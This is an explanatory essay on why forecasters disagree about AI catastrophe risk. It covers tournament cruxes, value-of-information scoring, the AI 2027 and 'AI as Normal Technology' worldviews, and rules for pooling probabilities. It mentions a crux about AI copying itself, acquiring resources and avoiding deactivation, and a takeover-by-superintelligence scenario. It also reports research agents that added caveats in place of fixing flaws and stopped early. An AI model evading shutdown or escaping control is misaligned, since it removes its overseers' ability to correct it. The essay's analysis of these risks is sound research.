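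The best crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can make effective plans to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. METR is an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the crux's effect with a typical pair, whom they call Blake and Yael.

| Chance of an existential catastrophe | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in percentage points |
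|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave a 15% chance that evaluators would find the abilities, and Yael gave 31.5%. The geometric mean of their odds corresponds to a probability of about 22%. The gap between them would be 30.3 points if evaluators found the abilities and 19.2 points if they didn't, so the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the logarithmic measure that the researchers prefer, resolving the crux would remove 5.35% of the gap.

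The convergence comes entirely from the case where evaluators find nothing and Yael becomes slightly less worried. If they find the abilities, the gap widens, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake's view hardly changes. Other sceptics would react more strongly than Blake. The median sceptic's forecast would rise tenfold, to 1%, but that person gave the discovery only a 1% chance.

Sceptics could hardly have expected to move further. A person's current credence must equal the probability-weighted average of the credences they might hold later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't coherently give more than a 10% chance to reaching 1% by 2030, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. People with such low forecasts can't coherently think that any crux is likely to change their minds, though a surprise could still move them a long way.

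Some answers would push the two sides apart. One question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their estimates of the risk by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's forecast would fall to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. The most informative crux for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. So each side would learn most from a change of mind among people like themselves, and the two sides trust each other's judgment less than Aumann's theorem requires.

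Participants also disagreed about what some events would mean. Ten of the 22 said that a year of more than 15% growth in the world economy before 2070 would make a catastrophe more likely, eight said less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Some thought such growth would show that people had learned to control very powerful AI, while others thought it would show how powerful AI had become. Such a boom would leave these participants further from agreement, even if all of them had forecast it correctly.

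### A longer horizon and a wider range of harms

The two sides' answers were much closer when the researchers asked about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and average life satisfaction below four out of ten. The figures below are medians, so they don't add up exactly.

| Chance that AI causes at least one of these outcomes | Concerned | Sceptics |
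|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time by 3023 | 40% | 30% |

For existential catastrophe before 2100, the concerned side's final forecast was about 170 times the sceptics'. If lesser disasters are included and the deadline stays the same, the ratio falls to less than five. Extending the horizon to a thousand years removes most of the remaining difference. Nobody has a track record of forecasting over a thousand years, so the near match between 40% and 30% may mean only that both sides are very unsure.

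Both sides expect AI to become highly capable. As with the economists' growth forecasts, much of their dispute is about what such AI would do to the world. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned side's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics expected that many important tasks, each a small part of the total, would still need people, or that robotics would progress slowly. The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that society would develop powerful AI but not use it widely, compared with 4% on the concerned side.

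### A crux that events have probably settled

One crux was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, a remaining Millennium Prize Problem, or an unsolved problem from David Hilbert's 1900 list. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, so the proof of November 2026 appears to settle the question. Under the rule, a panel of researchers at Open Philanthropy decides by judging whether AI supplied the key pieces of the solution.

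The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned participants did; their median forecast was 20%, against 10%. They had also said it would make little difference to the risk. The median sceptic's forecast of an existential catastrophe was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't, while the concerned participants' medians were 20% and about 24%. So one of the most striking achievements of AI has barely changed this dispute. Most of the other cruxes are events that have until 2030 to happen.

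### Whether better questions would help

Perhaps the participants didn't find the right questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) looked for better ones through interviews with 21 experts and three superforecasters. The researchers asked each person for plausible events that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They arranged the answers as a tree, in which the probability of each event depends on the events before it, and turned them into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then rated the questions.

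Both this study and the adversarial collaboration score a question by its value of information (VOI), the amount by which a person expects the answer to change his or her credence. If *C* is the crux and *U* is the main question, then

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U|C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C), P(U))

Here P(U|C) is the credence in *U* if the crux comes true. *D* measures the distance from the old credence, *p*, to the new one, *q*:

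D(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Dividing the result by the value of learning the answer to *U* itself gives a percentage. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a person who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. This person would raise the estimate of catastrophe to 28% if AI did this and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. Learning whether AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown is therefore worth about 2% as much as learning the answer to *U*, which was a high score for a concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration.

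McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of the questions they drew from interviews with the ten most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all ten popular questions, the best of which scored 0.28%. Among questions with a deadline of 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The raters were few and mostly sceptical about AI risk, so the exact multiple is unreliable, but the popular questions seem to be poor guides to long-run risk.

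Even the best question from the interviews, about AI causing deaths on a large scale followed by an ineffectual response, scored only 6.34%. The second best, about AI systems depriving many people of things like their vote, their bank accounts or their freedom to move, scored 3.55%. Better questions can therefore help, but the most informative ones for these raters are about harms that a government would want to prevent, so it can't wait for the answers.

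### What keeps the disagreement going

Differences in definition explain part of the gap. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, instead of about existential catastrophe, the median sceptic's forecast rose to 1% and the median concerned participant's to 32%. Some of the earlier forecasts had been low because the last survivors would be hard to kill. With the new question, the two medians still differed by a factor of 32.

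The cruxes can also be vaguely worded. A question about whether an AI will avoid deactivation, for example, could cover an AI that keeps copies of itself on several commercial cloud services or one that breaks into secure computing centres, which is much harder. A worried participant may imagine the alarming version and a sceptic the trivial one. They would then report different reactions to the question even if they would react in the same way to the event.

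Moral premises appear to matter less. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, used several language models to sort speakers' reasoning in debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast into definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. It traced the disagreement about existential risk mainly to causal premises about whether a complex system's behaviour follows from its design or emerges in ways nobody designed. On employment, the speakers differed over whether theories based on past technologies still apply. The analysis found no significant disagreement about moral values on either subject.

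Guests on one podcast are a narrow sample, and people who all endorse the aim of making AI benefit humanity can still disagree about the trade-offs. But the adversarial collaboration also suggests that differing values don't produce the difference in forecasts, though they may explain some disagreements about policy. Several sceptics in it said that even a 1% chance of catastrophe was too high, and one thought that 1% and 25% called for the same response from governments.

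There is less direct evidence about social and commercial interests. The founder of an AI company has financial reasons to predict rapid progress, and a researcher whose career depends on AI safety has reasons to think the danger is real. Neither study measured these motives. Most of the superforecasters have no obvious stake in AI, so commercial interest is unlikely to explain their low estimates. That explanation also fits poorly with the small differences LEAP found between industry staff and other experts, though few employees of the leading laboratories answered that survey.

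Social influence is more plausible, given how much weight participants put on changes of mind among their own peers. Rosenberg and colleagues think this mostly reflects trust. If people whose judgment you respect become worried, they have probably seen something important. This is a sensible way to learn from others, but it slows the spread of evidence between groups when each group trusts only its own members.

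Late feedback has stronger support as a cause. Most research on forecasting skill covers questions that resolve within two years, while the main question in both studies runs to 2100. A forecaster can therefore be wrong about extinction for decades without it affecting their score. Accuracy on short-term questions can't yet substitute for this feedback, given the near-zero correlations in the tournament. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030 and may show whether accuracy over five to eight years is associated with any particular view of the long run.

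However, people may respond to events more readily than the cruxes suggest. Concerned participants had often said that new policies would barely change their forecasts, yet some lowered them when politicians began to pay attention in spring 2023. Participants were guessing how they would react to hypothetical news, and nobody knows how good such guesses are. The figure of about 5% for the best crux therefore measures how much people expected to learn, which may be less than they will learn.

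The deepest cause seems to be the choice of reference class, the past cases a person uses to set a prior. Sceptics in the adversarial collaboration tended to compare AI with earlier technologies, as the essay *AI as Normal Technology* does. Those technologies usually spread slowly, and predictions of upheaval often failed. The concerned participants compared AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species, and pointed out that many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. Both sides accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about whether the extraordinary claim was that AI would destroy humanity or that humanity would survive alongside something more intelligent.

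Estimates of the risk depend partly on whether a person treats survival or extinction as the default. Suppose a sceptic thinks that five separate things must go wrong before humanity dies out, each with a 50% chance given the ones before it. The risk is then 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A concerned person might think instead that five things must go right for humanity to survive, each with an 80% chance given the ones before it. The chance of survival is then 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which leaves a risk of 67%. The second person is fairly optimistic about every step but still estimates a far higher risk. One of the concerned participants noticed this during the study and called the two ways of reasoning "default-success" and "default-failure".

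The evidence for this explanation comes from what participants wrote and said, so it can't establish that they chose a reference class before forming a view about AI. Someone who already feels that AI is dangerous may choose the comparison with mammals afterwards. But evidence can sometimes change priors of this kind. One concerned participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans arrived.

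## Two worldviews compared: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

Since April 2025, the best-documented dispute about AI's future has been between two small groups of writers. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far exceed human ability. Two weeks later, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI with electricity and the internet and expect its effects to take decades.

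Narayanan and Kapoor describe both positions as worldviews, meaning bundles of assumptions, vocabulary, predictions and ways of interpreting evidence that support one another. If people hold their beliefs about AI this way, a new fact will seldom settle a disagreement, because each side interprets it in light of its other beliefs. The two groups are a good test of this idea because they have debated in public, written replies to each other and written one essay together.

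Neither text is quite a forecast. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the team wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed. The story's pace roughly matched Kokotajlo's central estimate when they started writing. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor tried to describe the median outcome but gave no probabilities. Their essay is also partly a recommendation, because they think people can and should keep AI under control as they do other technologies.

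### Two causal chains

The AI Futures Project expects the decisive events to happen inside a few companies. In its reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it calls recursive self-improvement the key point of disagreement and expects it to begin within two to ten years. As AI takes over more of the research, progress speeds up, leading to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. The laboratories can then use it to overcome obstacles elsewhere, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. On this account, slow adoption by hospitals and accountants matters little compared with adoption by the laboratories, the government and the armed forces.

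Narayanan and Kapoor start from how technologies reach the economy. Researchers improve methods, companies turn the methods into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations and laws change to suit them. Every stage has its own speed limit, and the last is the slowest. For example, factory owners gained little from just replacing steam engines with electric motors. The gains came about forty years after the first central power station, when owners had redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

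Safety sets another limit. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because developers could not let them practise freely on public roads. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI system can't remove these limits by improving its own design, because they lie outside the system. A superintelligence would still have to wait for clinical trials, which often take ten to fifteen years.

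Both chains depend on bottlenecks, and Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much a bottleneck matters. Suppose AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Speed-up of the whole job |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
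| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain unable to do some research tasks, which would keep the total speed-up small. AI 2027 predicts that AI will eventually do all of these tasks, because faster research produces systems that can do what earlier ones could not.

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), where participants considered two other possibilities. Research could become almost fully automated but still run out of improvements to find. Alternatively, progress could keep requiring new kinds of work that only people can do, so researchers would stay busy however much they handed over to AI.

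The workshop also distinguished AI progress in the laboratory from its effects outside. How closely the effects follow the progress depends partly on how much data an AI needs to learn an unfamiliar job, and on how often the job requires trial and error in which each experiment has to wait for the result of the last. An AI could move from AI research into medicine or manufacturing with little delay if it learned quickly from a few examples, but not if it needed large amounts of data from each industry.

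### How each side reads the same evidence

Both groups expect AI to score as well as human experts on most existing benchmarks, or standard tests, within a few years. They disagree about what the scores mean. Narayanan and Kapoor say the tests don't measure what people take them to measure, a problem known as poor construct validity. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests recalling and applying legal knowledge, at which language models excel. It measures little of the skill needed to prepare a filing, where lawyers can reasonably disagree about strategy. The AI 2027 team accepts that a gap exists between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. The team treats some tests of research and programming as important evidence of how close automated AI research is.

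Average scores can also hide unreliability. An AI agent that succeeds 70% of the time might complete the same 70% of tasks on every attempt, so a firm could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably three times in ten at every task. Narayanan's team at Princeton measured this kind of reliability in models that three leading companies released over about two years. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a conference address, he reported that accuracy had risen dramatically while reliability had improved by only five or ten percentage points. This is some of the best evidence that a limit other than raw capability is holding back the use of AI, though better models or training might still remove that limit.

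The two sides describe AI's current diffusion in the same professions very differently, even though data should be able to settle the question. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, compared with 11% the year before. Depending on which of these figures they saw, a reader could conclude that AI has already transformed medicine or that almost nothing is happening.

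"Adoption" can mean several things. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, when a company makes a product available, from diffusion, when people change their work to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on a given day. Similarly, 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but people used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

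The AI Futures Project objects that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could take a tariff policy from a chatbot in one session. It also argues that the boldest users set the pace and that all the figures will rise. Each objection has some merit, but together they make it hard to say what level of use would count as slow adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor have noticed that each side becomes more certain of its interpretation as more data arrives.

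The two sides draw different conclusions even from the long history of self-driving cars. Narayanan and Kapoor see a limit imposed by safety. The AI Futures Project points out that some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. On this view, self-driving cars took decades because AI learns inefficiently from data, and future systems may learn much faster.

Toner and colleagues found the same pattern among the workshop's participants. Someone who expects slow progress might point out that leading models struggle to operate a mouse and keyboard. An opponent can reply that the software connecting the model to the computer is bad, and that performance will jump once somebody fixes it. If AI then takes over more research tasks, the sceptic can answer that those were the easy ones. Both replies are plausible, but they allow each side to keep its view after almost any result.

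### Whether the two views can be mixed

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that readers who look for a position halfway between the two, as many do, may end up with an "internally inconsistent hodgepodge", because each view rests on a different account of how technology affects society. For the same reason, they add, if their own view is wrong, it is probably wrong about everything.

Some mixtures of the two worldviews are inconsistent. For example, someone might expect a laboratory to build, by 2030, AI that learns, adapts and cooperates at least as well as the best humans, but also expect firms to need thirty years to integrate it into their work. Such a system could do most of the integration itself, so it is hard to see why that would take thirty years.

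Other mixtures of the two worldviews are also coherent. Toner and colleagues describe a future in which laboratories fully automate their own research but lack the data to make the resulting systems useful in other industries. A government that expected this would worry about oversight of the laboratories long before it worried about jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that a reader can coherently accept their economic argument without accepting their argument that people can control AI. In his 2026 address, Narayanan treated recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economic transformation and superintelligence as four separate dimensions of progress, none of which implies another. If he is right, people can combine views on them in many more than two ways. The forum post *AI is not normal technology* separates another pair of claims, objecting that gradual effects do not by themselves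 make AI continuous with past technologies.

The claim that the debaters talk past each other has better support. The AI 2027 team regularly asks what the world will look like in 2035 or 2045 if AI is a normal technology, and regards the lack of an answer as a weakness. Narayanan and Kapoor think detailed scenarios for such dates make sense only within the AI 2027 worldview, since institutions and political choices could lead to very different futures. Scott Alexander, another member of the AI 2027 team, was surprised that Narayanan and Kapoor wrote so little about recursive self-improvement in their essay. They did so because they believed it would not remove the outside bottlenecks.

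Sometimes the two sides misunderstand each other because they define a term differently. When Alexander argued that there was no reason evolution would have made humans perfect forecasters, he treated human ability as a matter of biology. Narayanan and Kapoor count people's training and tools as part of human ability, including any AI they use, so they thought his argument missed the point. They have had more success with live, moderated conversations, in which either side can ask what the other means. This suggests that the barrier between the worldviews is real but that patient explanation can overcome it.

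### Eleven agreements

In November 2025 the two sides published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Nicholas Carlini, an AI researcher, brought them together and wrote the first draft, which the others revised until it represented their views. They defined "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything humans can do, faster and more cheaply.

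With that definition, the two sides agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI deployed within the next decade would not be normal. They thought AI might match or beat human experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, and that it might still be unreliable at booking a flight in 2029. They expected no strong AGI before 2029 and expected AI to matter at least as much as the internet.

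They then agreed on several points of policy:

- Researchers should keep working on alignment, the problem of making AI behave as people intend, but nobody should rely on it as the only defence.
- AI systems should not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should disclose their safety measures, submit to independent audits and protect whistleblowers.
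- Governments should build the expertise to follow what AI can do and how widely people use it.
- The spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and governments can help it along.
- A rapid rise in AI capability that happened in secret would be dangerous, and governments should watch for one.

Some of the forecasts are weaker than they look. Few people would deny that something is "possible", and the statement about strong AGI follows almost directly from its definition. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, the three members of the AI 2027 team who signed, barely accepted the 2029 date because their median dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2035 and 2033. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted it because they don't expect strong AGI soon. They also doubt that a laboratory could build it without a long period of real-world feedback.

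The policy list is more substantial, because people can support an audit for different reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor value controls outside the model because they think such controls can work indefinitely. The AI 2027 team wants them too, but to gain time, and expects them to fail once AI is far more capable than people. A law requiring independent audits would suit both sides today, though they would disagree about whether it was enough.

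The idea for the essay came from the CSET workshop, which Larsen, Kapoor and Carlini attended. They spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none. This agreement helps the two sides cooperate, but it also makes it less likely that events will soon show which worldview is right. If both sides give an event the same probability, seeing it happen should not change the odds between their worldviews. Most of the evidence that could separate them will arrive later, perhaps after governments have made the decisions that depend on it. The two sides said they were working together on measures that might give an earlier answer.

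### The predictions so far

One shared forecast already looks too cautious. The joint essay said that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede list the mathematical results that followed in 2026. In May, AI disproved an eighty-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. OpenAI released a proof of the Navier–Stokes problem in September and hundreds of solutions to other open questions in October. The Riemann proof came in November.

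The word "independently" leaves some room for argument. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the work until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof has to give people understanding, and they think the AI proofs have not. Mathematics is also unusual among the sciences because a computer can check an answer without an experiment. But few people in 2025 would have read the joint forecast as allowing for results like these three years early. Both sides were wrong, though the error probably counts more heavily against Narayanan and Kapoor, since the AI 2027 team had thought much faster progress quite likely.

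The surprise has not brought the two positions together. Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Yudkowsky argues that the methods behind the proof should work for anything people can definitely test, including improvements to AI. Narayanan had said in July that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to verify, and he expects self-improvement to make AI faster and more efficient without giving it human creativity. Both therefore think AI excels when results can be checked, but they disagree about how much of AI research fits that description.

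Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction of their own. In 2025 they wrote that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, especially humans working in teams with simple software. They reasoned that some error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that good forecasters are already close to that limit. The Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, shows what being close to the limit means. If an event truly has a 70% chance, someone who forecasts 70% gets an average score of

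0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21

Someone who forecasts 60% gets 0.22. Lower scores are better, so even a perfect judge of the odds would beat that forecaster by very little. The AI Futures Project accepts that forecasting accuracy has a limit but sees no reason why humans should have reached it. It argues that people in 1980 might have wrongly thought professional pundits were the best possible forecasters, since researchers later identified superforecasters and found better ways to combine many people's forecasts.

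Results from the forecasting platform Metaculus are the closest thing to a test. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). Coming first in a large field takes some luck, so a comparison of teams is more informative. On questions from May to August, a team of ten professional forecasters led a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026). The gap was similarly small in the spring but had been 20 points a year before that.

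So the prediction has barely survived, because AI has caught up with trained humans but has not clearly passed them. The AI systems should now level off near the professionals if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the limit, and pull ahead if the AI Futures Project is right. Two close results in a row fit a limit slightly better, but they also fit AI being about to overtake the professionals. The next few seasons should be more informative than most of the evidence in this dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor complicate the comparison by counting people who use AI tools as humans, since better AI would improve those people's forecasts too.

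In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario, *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI could replace a leading company's human programmers at the start of 2027, about 1.75 years after publication. At 75% speed, this would take 1.75 / 0.75, or about 2.3 years, which means mid-2027. This assumes that the pace stays constant and that the project graded its own scenario fairly.

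The scenario's misses were mostly about society and politics. China had not merged its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, as the scenario predicted, and a survey showed no rise in how much the public cares about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor had found the same imbalance in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about 2026. They thought its predictions about the technology were eerily accurate, but that its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo conceded. This supports their claim that technical progress is easier to predict than its effects, and is a reason to be wary of the later, more political chapters of any detailed AI scenario.

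### What each side has concluded since

The AI 2027 team moved its dates later and then earlier again. Between publication and the joint essay, Kokotajlo's median for strong AGI went from 2028 to 2030 and Lifland's from 2031 to 2035. The team's more recent updates concern an earlier milestone, an "automated coder", which it defines as AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss all its human programmers than stop using it. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. By the summer, their dates were slightly earlier still. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

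The summer update added a method based on how much AI speeds up programming. If AI doubles a programmer's speed, the gain over working without it is 2 − 1 = 1. Kokotajlo estimated that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times, or a gain of 19. Growing from 1 to 19 therefore takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

The answer depends heavily on the starting speed-up, and estimates of it vary widely. METR measured a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2 times, which it thought was too low because the people who expected the most from AI were less likely to take part. Anthropic employees who answered an internal survey in April gave estimates that averaged four times, which may well be too high.

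| Current speed-up from AI | Basis | Months until a speed-up of 20 times |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 times | METR's lowest figure | 44 |
| 2 times | Kokotajlo's estimate | 21 |
| 4 times | Anthropic's staff survey | 13 |

Disagreement about how much AI helps programmers today alone shifts the forecast by more than two and a half years. Two other methods, based on company revenue and on the length of task AI can complete, gave dates close to Kokotajlo's. This made him more confident, though he had also chosen the inputs to those methods. A colleague thought the full model was overconfident and lowered its estimated chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

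Narayanan and Kapoor have kept their framework but stated its limits more clearly. In September 2025 they wrote that it applied even if AI began to improve itself, although they conceded in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong in that case. In his July 2026 address Narayanan said the framework was correct "unless and until" there was some discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He now thinks laboratories can achieve a form of self-improvement, but that it won't suddenly put everyone out of work.

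His main example is software. He said that coding and debugging were perhaps a third of a software engineer's job before AI, and that AI has not sped up the rest, which includes working out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. By Amdahl's law, making that third 20 times faster would make the whole job only about 1.5 times faster. The coding speed-up that the AI Futures Project forecasts could therefore happen on schedule and still leave most engineers employed, at least until AI can do the other two-thirds.

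Both sides now study whether AI can do AI research, which Narayanan and Kapoor once treated as a side issue. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars for computing. The papers' original authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but abandoned them after testing them on poor or artificial data. When their own automated reviews found faults, the agents added caveats instead of changing their approach. They also stopped with hours left and more than half of the budget for AI models unspent.

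Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their known position could influence the research, and say they recruited colleagues who don't all share it. Some of those colleagues doubt that the agents lacked creativity and think they became stuck on early ideas. The study also doesn't settle whether AI must be good at open-ended research for progress to accelerate, since a laboratory might achieve a lot with improvements that a computer can check. Kapoor and Narayanan plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models and would like to include opponents of their view in the core team.

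## Whether probabilities can serve as the common language

The AI Futures Project publishes its expectations as probabilities, while Narayanan and Kapoor chose not to put numbers on theirs. They disagree about method as well as about AI. If everyone stated their beliefs as probabilities, a government could combine them and work out which policy would do best on average. Bayesians, who treat probability as a measure of rational belief, think governments should do this. Sceptics answer that the probabilities given for an AI catastrophe are guesses and lend policy a false authority. Other philosophers and statisticians would keep probability but represent a belief by a range of numbers instead of one.

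### The case for a single number

Suppose a minister can take a precaution that costs 2 units and halves the chance of a loss of 100. If the chance of the loss is *p*, the precaution saves an expected

0.5 × p × 100 = 50p

The precaution is worth taking when 50*p* is more than 2, or when *p* is above 4%. A minister who wants the best expected result and rejects the precaution is acting as if the chance were below 4%, even if the minister has never thought of a number. Bayesians conclude that the minister should state the number so that others can challenge it.

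The Dutch book argument holds that rational credences must obey the laws of probability. It defines your credence in a claim as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this the betting interpretation. Suppose you have 60% credence that AI will cause mass unemployment by 2040 and 60% credence that it won't. You would pay $0.60 for a ticket on each claim, or $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so you lose $0.20 whatever happens. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book, and only people whose credences obey the laws of probability are safe from one.

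The argument doesn't determine which probability to hold, since someone who gives an AI catastrophe a 0.1% chance and someone who gives it 20% can both be consistent. It also depends on everyone having a single price for every ticket. Someone might buy at 0.05 or less, sell at 0.15 or more, and refuse to trade in between, and no bookmaker could exploit that gap. In a thesis on scientific uncertainty and decisions, the philosopher Bradley criticises Dutch book arguments for this kind of reason and defends sets of probabilities instead.

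The practical case for numbers is stronger, because people can mean very different things by the same word. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan, an engineer who has interviewed climate scientists and other experts about their forecasts, describes an exercise in which senior science advisers to the US Environmental Protection Agency put numbers on words such as "likely". They disagreed by a factor of about 10,000 on the lowest probability that "likely" could mean. Forecasters can also update a number as news arrives, even for a unique event. On Metaculus, they gave a Russian invasion of Ukraine a 34% chance in mid-December 2021 and 70% on 11 February 2022, thirteen days before it began.

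### Two experts and one precaution

The minister now asks two experts for the chance of the loss. One says 0.1% and the other says 20%. These estimates are close to the final medians of the two sides in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk. The precaution isn't worth its cost on the first estimate but is well worth it on the second, so the minister needs a way to combine them.

*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes the two most common methods. The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean of the probabilities. The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. For a yes-or-no question, this is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds. With equal weights, the linear pool gives

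(0.001 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.1005, or about 10%

The experts' odds are about 0.001 and exactly 0.25, so the logarithmic pool gives

√(0.001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.016, which is a probability of about 1.6%

| Estimate used | Chance of the loss | Expected saving | Saving minus the cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical expert | 0.1% | 0.05 | −1.95 |
| Worried expert | 20% | 10 | +8 |
| Arithmetic mean | 10% | 5 | +3 |
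| Geometric mean of the odds | 1.6% | 0.8 | −1.2 |

The minister should take the precaution if the arithmetic mean is the right way to pool the experts' probabilities, and refuse it if the geometric mean is. The experts and the stakes are the same in both cases, so the policy depends on the pooling rule.

The arithmetic mean follows from the ordinary laws of probability if exactly one expert is right and the minister gives each a 50% chance of being that one. *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for this rule and considers someone who has no idea which of two experts to trust. The geometric mean of the odds suits experts who have each seen part of the evidence, and it gives the same answer whether the minister pools their estimates before or after new evidence arrives. Suppose both experts see evidence that is ten times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Their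 estimates rise to 1% and 71%, which average 36%. If the minister instead averages first and then applies the same evidence to the 10% average, the answer is 53%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 14% either way.

The geometric mean is flawed in a different way, because it depends on how finely people divide up the possibilities. Suppose the sceptical expert's 0.1% consists of 0.09% for accidents and 0.01% for misuse, while the worried expert's 20% consists of 2% for accidents and 18% for misuse. Pooling accidents, misuse and no catastrophe as separate outcomes gives a total risk of 0.9% instead of 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean remains 10%.

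The rules also treat extreme opinions very differently. If the sceptical expert instead said one in a million, the arithmetic mean would barely move, but the geometric mean would fall from 1.6% to 0.05%. How sure the sceptic is therefore hardly affects the arithmetic mean, but a single very confident sceptic can outweigh almost anyone when the geometric mean is used.

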